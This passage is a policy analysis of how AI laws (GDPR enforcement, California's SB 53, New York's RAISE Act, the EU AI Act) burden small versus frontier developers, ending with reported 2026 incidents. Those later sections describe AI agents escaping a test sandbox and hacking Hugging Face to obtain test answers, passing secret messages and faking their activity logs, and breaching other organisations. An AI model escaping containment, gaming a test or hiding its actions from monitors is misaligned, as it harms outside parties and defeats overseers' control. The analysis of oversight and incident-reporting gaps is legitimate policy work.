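Two Italian cases are unusually similar to the comparison between Wren and Condor. In early 2023 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, blocked both Replika, a "virtual friend" chatbot made by the San Francisco startup Luka, and OpenAI's ChatGPT. It later fined both companies because they had no proper legal basis for using people's data, had inadequate privacy policies, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI had also failed to report a data breach. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and, according to the Garante's *AI*, Luka €5 million.

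OpenAI would have paid more than Luka in euros, but less relative to its revenue. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at about $3.7 billion, so the fine was around 0.4% of that. Luka would have needed more than $1.2 billion in annual revenue for its €5 million fine to be as small a share.

OpenAI then escaped its fine on jurisdictional grounds. Ireland's regulator had recognised the company's Irish subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations from before that date, but in March 2026 a court in Rome ruled that the whole case should have moved to Ireland as soon as OpenAI had a base there. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law, so Ireland could still take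 up the case. The law firm describes the choice of a European base as a strategic way to manage risk.

A startup could in principle do the same, but it would need a real European office before the regulator reached a decision. Luka had appealed by May 2025. If Luka has no such office and loses its appeal, it will have paid for violations that the larger company hasn't had to answer for.

Clearview AI, which built a facial-recognition tool from photographs on the internet, has no European office and has mostly ignored its fines. France fined it a second time for failing to obey the first decision.

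### What regulators get without a fine

The Italian block on ChatGPT had more effect than the fine. Within weeks of the block, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let users keep their data out of training and introduced age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Ireland got similar results from talks and a lawsuit. After talks with the Irish regulator, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts for almost a year, then resumed after giving users more notice and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the regulator asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot, and X agreed the next month to stop permanently.

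European regulators did change what the frontier labs did, though at no direct financial cost to the labs. Under the deterrence condition, that gives a lab little reason to ask permission first. If the worst outcome is having to stop, a lab can break the rule until a regulator objects, then comply and keep whatever it has gained.

### Two counts that point in opposite directions

Luka's fine was under appeal when last reported, so it is not yet final. Seven of the other targets in the table received penalties or restrictions that still stood when last reported. Six were small: Clearview, Pieces, DoNotPay and the three online-shop schemes. The seventh, DeepSeek, lost access to the Italian market but paid no fine. No frontier lab in the table has paid a lasting fine. This count supports the prediction that enforcement falls on small companies.

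All four investigations opened in early 2026 concerned Grok, after people used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. All of them targeted xAI, a frontier lab, or its sister company X.

Counting only final penalties probably exaggerates the bias against small developers, because cases against them end sooner. DoNotPay settled on the day the FTC announced its case, while a typical Irish inquiry into a technology giant takes three years before the appeal starts. But counting all investigations exaggerates the pressure on frontier labs, since many produce no result. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states began investigating ChatGPT in spring 2023, and three years later none had published a final decision on its launch.

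## Whom do the AI safety laws cover, and what does compliance cost?

Unlike the GDPR, the AI safety laws in California and New York cover only developers that train very large models, and they fine only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models also apply to much smaller developers, but impose the heaviest duties only on developers of the most powerful models.

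This weakens the simplest form of the prediction. California's AI safety law doesn't allow fines against a 20-person startup, so the state can't use it to fine the startup while sparing OpenAI. Small developers still face ordinary consumer law, rules on risky uses of AI, and some duties that come with modifying another company's model.

### Thresholds and maximum penalties

All three laws measure a model partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²³ operations cost about $140,000, 10²⁵ about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million.

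The state columns below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote New York's RAISE Act in 2026.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU AI Act: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties available from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2026 |
| Smallest model covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Roughly 10²³ operations |
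| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of such models with over $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates | Same as California | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, plus an office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
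| Relief for smaller developers | Lighter duties and no civil penalty | Same as California, plus an exemption for academic research at New York colleges | Simpler ways to comply, and less paperwork for many open-source models |

Under SB 53, a developer above both thresholds must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model.

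A developer that passes the computing threshold but not the revenue one has fewer duties under SB 53. It must publish a short report with basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and not mislead people about catastrophic risk. The penalty clause covers only the larger developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without owing a civil penalty under it.

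Even for the largest developers, most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold.

New York's law now closely matches California's but is stricter in a few details. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Larger developers must also help fund the new office and file a disclosure statement, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day it is missing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the office's power to write and enforce rules as broad, so New York's requirements could grow without another vote in the legislature.

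The EU's rules for general-purpose models have no revenue threshold. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though open-source providers can skip some of the documentation. A provider that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model must also test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

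The AI Act usually caps fines for small businesses at the lower of a percentage of revenue and a fixed sum, but this relief doesn't extend to the fines for general-purpose models. A startup with €20 million in revenue could therefore be fined up to €15 million, which is 75% of its revenue. The Commission would be unlikely to impose that much because it has to keep fines proportionate.

### The arithmetic for a lab with $50 billion in revenue

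Suppose a frontier lab earns $50 billion a year and commits one violation.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of yearly revenue | Time the lab takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

California would have to prove 1,500 violations of SB 53 to match the EU's maximum penalty for one violation of its law. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. A missing document presumably counts as one, while a lab that ignored its own safety plan in 20 separate tests might have committed 20, for a maximum penalty of $20 million.

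If the lab expects a 10% chance of being punished, a $1 million penalty deters only violations that earn it less than $100,000. The lab brings in $137 million a day, so if skipping a test let it release a model one day sooner, and the release raised that day's revenue by 0.1%, or $137,000, the violation would be profitable. At the same odds, the EU's maximum penalty would deter violations worth up to $150 million, provided the lab believed that the Commission would impose it and courts would uphold it. The GDPR's enforcement record gives the lab some reason to doubt both.

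Because the two state laws fix the maximum fine, it also falls hardest, relative to revenue, on the smallest developers they cover. A $1 million fine is 0.17% of revenue for a developer that takes in $600 million, about 83 times the share that the $50 billion lab would pay.

### How the maximum fell

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have tied some penalties to the cost of training. For a violation that caused serious harm, the state could have sought up to 10% of what the model's computing power cost, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the penalty for a first violation would have been at most $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

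Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, then sponsored SB 53. On July 9, 2025, he announced amendments that made it a transparency law for the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening startups.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the concessions legislators made to opponents. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030.

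The higher threshold helped mid-sized developers, while the lower maximum fine helped only developers large enough to be fined, including every big frontier lab. The lower maximum probably changed little for the biggest labs, since a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in even $10 million in less than two hours.

In March 2026, New York's legislature also replaced a computing-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

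In November 2026, California Governor Newsom's administration recommended mandatory independent testing, a state power to shut down dangerous models and baseline standards for *all* AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Taken literally, the last recommendation would end the exemption for small developers. Four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations by December 1 (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026), but the legislature had not passed any.

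### Should the trigger be the model or the company?

Legislators chose computing thresholds as a proxy for danger when using more computing power in training was the main way to make models more capable. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that this proxy is already failing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover.

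DeepSeek's R1, which the California committee named as an example of a modern frontier model, is an even clearer case. The published size and training data of its base model suggest that training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 3% of SB 53's threshold.

Computing power is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. If a covered model produces a more efficient design and the lab uses it to train a second model below the threshold, it is unclear whether the law covers the second model. Two states could answer these questions differently, and labs have an incentive to choose whichever answer keeps them just below the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training runs to catch them, which costs both sides money without improving safety.

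Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. A law could apply to any developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development. They expect frontier development to involve five to ten American companies. A company-based law could also cover dangers that aren't tied to a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or someone stealing a valuable training method.

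SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine the two approaches. They cover developers that train a large enough model, and a developer's revenue determines how much it has to do. The table compares this combination with a trigger based only on computing and with a hypothetical trigger of $1 billion a year in spending.

| Case | Computing trigger (10²⁶) | Spending trigger ($1 billion) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
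| A startup with no revenue spends $2 billion and trains a model above 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered | Light duties, no civil penalty |
| A $50 billion lab trains a dangerous model with only 10²⁵ operations | Missed | Covered | Misses this model |
| A small lab spends $50 million and discovers how to make a 10²⁵ model dangerous | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A retailer spends $2 billion on AI for advertising and stock control | Not covered | Covered needlessly | Not covered |

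An AI startup can be worth billions before it has any revenue. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a lab co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product to sell. SB 53's revenue test also uses the previous calendar year, so a lab whose sales rose sharply in February would not face the heavier duties until the following January.

A spending trigger fixes this and also covers a big lab's small models. The law would have to define AI research carefully to exclude the retailer, and companies would have an incentive to relabel their spending. Neither trigger covers a small lab with an efficient method. Such labs may become more common as AI systems take over more of AI research, and if one of them caused a disaster, it probably couldn't pay the damages.

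The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. It told the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the model is below the computing threshold.

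### Where small developers are still exposed

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit, and use in some medical products. These rules depend on what a system does, so they apply to companies of every size. If Wren adapted a general chatbot to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and would need risk management, documentation and human oversight for that system.

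For these uses, small businesses do get the lower maximum fine. Wren, with €4 million in revenue, could be fined at most 3% of that, or €120,000, for breaking its main duties as a provider. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

California has been adding similar rules. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which covers companion chatbots that talk to children. Operators must assess the risks to child users and submit to independent child-safety audits. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other state imposes either requirement. *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (WilmerHale, 2026) reports that a child who suffers actual harm can sue, while every other AI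 and privacy bill in that session left enforcement to public officials. Makers of companion chatbots are often small, like Replika's developer, Luka.

State consumer law can cost a small developer more than SB 53 costs a frontier lab. California's unfair-competition statute allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation against a business of any size. If Wren repeated its false claim about outside testing to 400 customers, and a court counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 million, a quarter of Wren's yearly revenue. California could recover at most the same amount under SB 53 if the $50 billion lab lied once about a catastrophic risk. The consumer statute also applies to the lab, whose theoretical maximum penalty would be far higher with a hundred million users.

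Startups sometimes overestimate the legal exposure that comes from modifying a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, reaching that threshold would cost Wren roughly $4.6 million at the prices assumed earlier, which is more than it earns in a year.

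SB 53 is harder to interpret. It defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, which seems to exclude Wren. But the computing total includes the original training run as well as later modifications, so the state could argue that fine-tuning a model already above 10²⁶ is enough to qualify. Wren would then only have to file some basic reports, and would face no civil penalty. Condor, the company with $2 billion in revenue, would take on the full set of duties.

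### What compliance costs

The claim that compliance costs fall hardest on small developers is strongest for fixed costs. Suppose a safety plan, the testing behind it and the required reports take ten employees who cost $400,000 each. That $4 million would be 0.008% of revenue for the $50 billion lab, 0.8% for a developer with $500 million and 100% for Wren. Under SB 53, Wren avoids nearly all of this cost.

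The best-known official estimate of what the EU's high-risk rules cost comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*. For a system that costs €170,000 to build, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and outside verification another €3,000 to €7,500, together adding 5% to 9% to the cost of the system.

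The larger expense is a quality management system, the set of internal procedures a company uses to check its own work. The study estimated that setting one up from nothing would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. If one euro is counted as one dollar, setup would cost 5% to 8% of Wren's yearly revenue and under 0.02% of Condor's, and Condor probably has such a system already.

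The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used these figures in 2021 to argue that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000. Researchers who had worked on the study replied that many companies already had a quality management system and wouldn't have to pay for another. The figures are forecasts made before the Act's final text existed, so they are useful mainly for showing how much of the cost is fixed.

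Evidence on the compliance costs companies have actually borne comes from other kinds of regulation. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated that from 2002 to 2014 the average American firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance work. They combined records of the jobs at each workplace with data on the tasks those jobs involve.

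The share rose with size until a workplace had about 500 employees, then declined. This pattern would make sense if many rules exempt small companies and large companies spread their fixed costs over more staff, so that mid-sized companies pay the largest share. However, the method counts only employees, so it misses the outside lawyers and consultants that small companies are more likely to use. If AI laws follow the same pattern, the greater concern is a company that has just crossed a threshold, rather than a startup like Wren.

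### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR is an example of a law that covers nearly everyone. After it took effect in May 2018, the number of European technology venture deals fell by roughly a quarter relative to American ones, according to *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021) by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman. Investors may have expected high compliance costs, or just disliked the uncertainty, which could have faded once the rules became familiar.

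In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They estimate that about a third of the available apps disappeared because of the GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

In a third study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg measured concentration directly. They tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for European visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising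 suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

The websites' choices suggest that regulation could hurt small companies even when they are exempt from the paperwork. A customer who fears liability may prefer a well-known supplier with a large legal department. A hospital might choose Condor's AI system over Wren's because Condor publishes a safety plan, even though no law requires Wren to have one.

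### Do the laws protect incumbents?

Critics who accuse legislators of protecting the frontier labs from competition have a coherent economic argument. The biggest labs have already paid for safety teams and testing, and according to SB 53, the major developers had voluntarily made safety plans an industry practice. Turning that practice into a legal duty costs them little, while a new competitor has to build everything from scratch. On this view, a large lab could rationally support a law that raises its own costs if the law raises its rivals' costs more.

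The $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act addresses most of this concern. A rival can train a frontier model, sell it and grow to half a billion dollars in revenue before the expensive duties begin. At that point, the $4 million in the earlier example is 0.8% of revenue, which is unlikely to stop anyone. New York's amendment adopted the kind of revenue threshold that Appenzeller and Perault had wanted for startups.

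The labs' lobbying gives the argument only mixed support. Anthropic backed SB 53 in 2025, but OpenAI opposed it, although as an incumbent it should also have wanted a barrier to competitors if the argument is right. The committee's analysis lists several technology trade groups as opposing the bill or demanding changes. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law in August 2026, after its models had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may have wanted to burden competitors, but a company might also make that request to repair its reputation or to get one clear set of rules.

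The threshold does not spare small developers the cost of rules that depend on what a product does. A two-person startup with a companion chatbot for teenagers has to arrange a child-safety audit before it has much revenue to pay for one. Small developers can also face costs under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, where the first duties can apply once a developer has spent about $140,000 on computing power. The argument that regulation protects incumbents is much more plausible for these rules than for SB 53, though critics attack SB 53 more often.

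## Did the incidents of 2026 bring enforcement against frontier labs?

The incidents led to several investigations and one major lawsuit, all against frontier labs. By early December 2026, no regulator had announced a fine or settlement over the incidents.

### From the break-in to the lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe how agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

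Anthropic then disclosed that one of its own models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Meta's systems had also broken into outside organisations.

OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the July attack. They could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. Prosecutors who rely on a company's internal investigation face a similar problem, because the company under suspicion helps decide what the investigators look at.

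The first official demands came within weeks. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August under its consumer-protection law, and members of Congress asked for key records, to little effect. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in early September. He served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites the BBC as saying the suit appears to be the first by a US state over the attack.

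That is fast compared with Ireland's privacy regulator, which typically takes about three years to decide a case against a technology giant. But California has only begun its case and could easily take as long to finish it.

### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to a summary of the complaint in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*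 (2026).

The most striking allegation is that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is probably reliable, since the state says it came from OpenAI. But some of these incidents may have been brief escapes that harmed nobody, rather than attacks. The public can't tell how many, because OpenAI has not published details of them all.

California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that the suit appears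 to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

OpenAI has a point, since Anthropic and Meta also had break-ins and California has not announced a suit against either. But the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been much larger, and a prosecutor has more reason to sue a company that withholds documents. OpenAI may also have attracted attention by publishing so much. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

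The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, remove the danger to the public and give up any profits from the conduct. It also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations:

- If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the maximum is $400,000. A lab with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes that in every four minutes.
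- If each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the agents took against Hugging Face is a violation, the maximum is $88 million, or about 15 hours of revenue.
- If OpenAI's safety promises misled a million customers and each counts as a violation, the maximum is $5 billion, or about five weeks of revenue.

Profits are even harder to calculate. The main model behind the attack was an internal one that OpenAI said it didn't intend to release, so OpenAI may have earned nothing from it directly. The state would probably have to argue that OpenAI saved money or time by skimping on safeguards.

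A court order could matter more than any of these sums. OpenAI depends on testing new models, and a judge could forbid some tests until the company has better monitoring. In late September it announced a pause in training its most capable models, but the pause ended on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire. OpenAI chose when to end that pause, but it would need a judge's permission to end an injunction.

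### Why the state used older laws

The suit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, not on SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is an activity that interferes with the health, safety or rights of a whole community, such as a factory polluting a town's river.

These laws let the state challenge conduct that SB 53 may not cover, such as a careless test that injures nobody. They also support the orders the state is seeking. But they are vague. OpenAI can argue that no rule specified how much monitoring was enough, and that an attack on one company did not harm the public at large. The state contends in its complaint that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time.

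Neither law has a revenue threshold. If a court decides that testing a dangerous agent without adequate monitoring is an unfair practice or a nuisance, its decision will also be a precedent for cases against small developers. SB 53 exempts Wren, the 20-person developer, from its safety-plan requirement and its fines, but this precedent would still apply to Wren. A judge would presumably expect less monitoring of a less dangerous agent. Even so, California's suit against a frontier lab could create a duty that is relatively more expensive for small developers to meet.

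SB 53 might have supported part of the case. It requires the largest developers to follow their published plans for managing catastrophic risk. California alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. But the state would have had to tie that failure to catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and it could have won at most $1 million per violation.

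*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group says OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. SB 53 requires summaries of such assessments.

This complaint should be easier to check than anything in California's suit, because it depends only on whether OpenAI published an adequate summary. But only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and he has not publicly acted on the accusation. If he sued and won, the maximum penalty for one missing summary would equal about 11 minutes of revenue for a lab that makes $50 billion a year. That is little to gain from a lawsuit, which may be part of the reason the state used older laws instead.

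Other states have also used older laws against OpenAI. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Florida sued over the risks of ChatGPT. The suit combined consumer-law, public nuisance and several other claims, sought up to $10,000 per violation and named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users, Boone reports. Nearly all the state litigation against OpenAI concerned its public chatbot rather than the testing of unreleased models.

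### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

The incidents of 2026 probably did not bring enforcement against frontier labs under American state law. Arnold and Llerena examined California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, from bodily injury to a catastrophe as the laws define it. The attack on Hugging Face caused no such harm.

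The fourth kind concerns deception by a model, and it has three conditions:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. This happens outside a test designed to make the model behave that way.
3. The behaviour demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and hadn't planned an attack on a real company. They were unsure about the first because nobody had said publicly whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, METR later found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the first condition look much easier to meet.

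They considered the third condition the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk of catastrophe somewhat, and this attack was far less severe than one that causes mass death or a billion dollars of damage. California's emergency-services office seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since one of its officials told legislators on August 10 that the attack had not met the threshold.

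LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out another gap in SB 53. The duty to report applies only to incidents involving a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and public data doesn't show whether the internal model most responsible for the attack was that large. New York could not have penalised OpenAI in any case, because its penalties don't take effect until January 2027.

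Even a mandatory report under SB 53 would have had to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed more than that.

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, the tougher bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have revealed the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring before July, though an auditor who checks a company once a year could easily miss a flaw in one testing environment.

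### The EU's requests for information

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties.

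News reports are less consistent about who received the requests. Constantin relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic got them after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October only that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The Commission's statements support the claim that it is questioning frontier labs, but don't confirm which ones.

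The European Commission's early steps include requesting information and evaluating a model directly, with help from independent experts. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must open proceedings and let the company see the file and reply to its preliminary findings. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since August 10, sets out these procedures. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on October 9 to discuss losses of control, according to its *AI Scientific Panel*.

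In June 2026 only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They have to supervise every frontier lab that sells in the EU, while a single lab can hire 40 lawyers for one case.

The AI Office may also lack legal authority over testing before release. The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin reports that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the July test. LawAI argues that the Act does apply to the incident, because OpenAI had already released one of the models involved. It accepts that the Act generally covers only models on the EU market, and that OpenAI never meant to release the internal model behind most of the attack. But agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol on July 9, before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. If the Act applies,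 LawAI adds, a proper report would have to cover the internal model too.

LawAI also has to address the Act's definition of a serious incident, which lists deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. A cyberattack that causes no physical damage may not qualify. The Commission's guidelines do count serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind the courts.

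OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, an online library of software packages. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the law may partly explain the difference. If the narrow reading of the law is right, a lab could avoid the duty to report by keeping its most dangerous models internal. A small developer that has to sell its model to survive doesn't have that option.

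### Australia, and the position in December

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The government is reportedly planning tougher rules, but it has not announced a case against OpenAI. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about this breach, according to LawAI.

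| Matter | Legal basis | Latest stage reported by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama's inquiry into OpenAI | Consumer-protection law | Subpoena issued in August |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Filed on November 16 |
| The Midas Project's accusation | SB 53 | No state action announced |
| The AI Office's requests | EU AI Act | Commission questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in late November |
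| Medicare breach | None announced | Government planning tougher AI rules |

The fourth row relies on Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, for the names of the two labs.

Every target in the table is a frontier lab. This is fairly weak evidence against the pursuit claim, the prediction that small developers are more likely to face a case for each violation they commit. Few small developers run tests on this scale, so hardly any could have committed the same violation. And one lawsuit for more than 80 losses of control may still be a low rate of enforcement, depending on how many of those incidents broke the law.

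### What the 2025 agreement and past settlements suggest

OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, needed approval from California officials to restructure its business in 2025. Bonta gave his approval in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. Among other things, OpenAI agreed to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model.

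OpenAI needed the state's consent, so the state got promises about safety in those talks without proving that the company had done anything wrong. But it relied on a committee inside OpenAI to check the company's models, and a year later it was accusing OpenAI of ignoring its own safety policies and stonewalling investigators. It isn't clear whether the committee ever reviewed the July test. An outside monitor who reported to the state might have told Bonta about the earlier escapes months before Hugging Face noticed the attack, but only if OpenAI had given the monitor access to its internal tests.

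The record of other large companies suggests that this case will also end in a settlement. OpenAI would promise better monitoring, accept some outside checks and pay an amount that is small next to its revenue. It has already started on the outside checks. Mills (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* that, on the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. This may be a real improvement, but it also helps OpenAI argue that a court-appointed monitor is unnecessary. Boeing similarly ended up with a compliance consultant that it chose itself.

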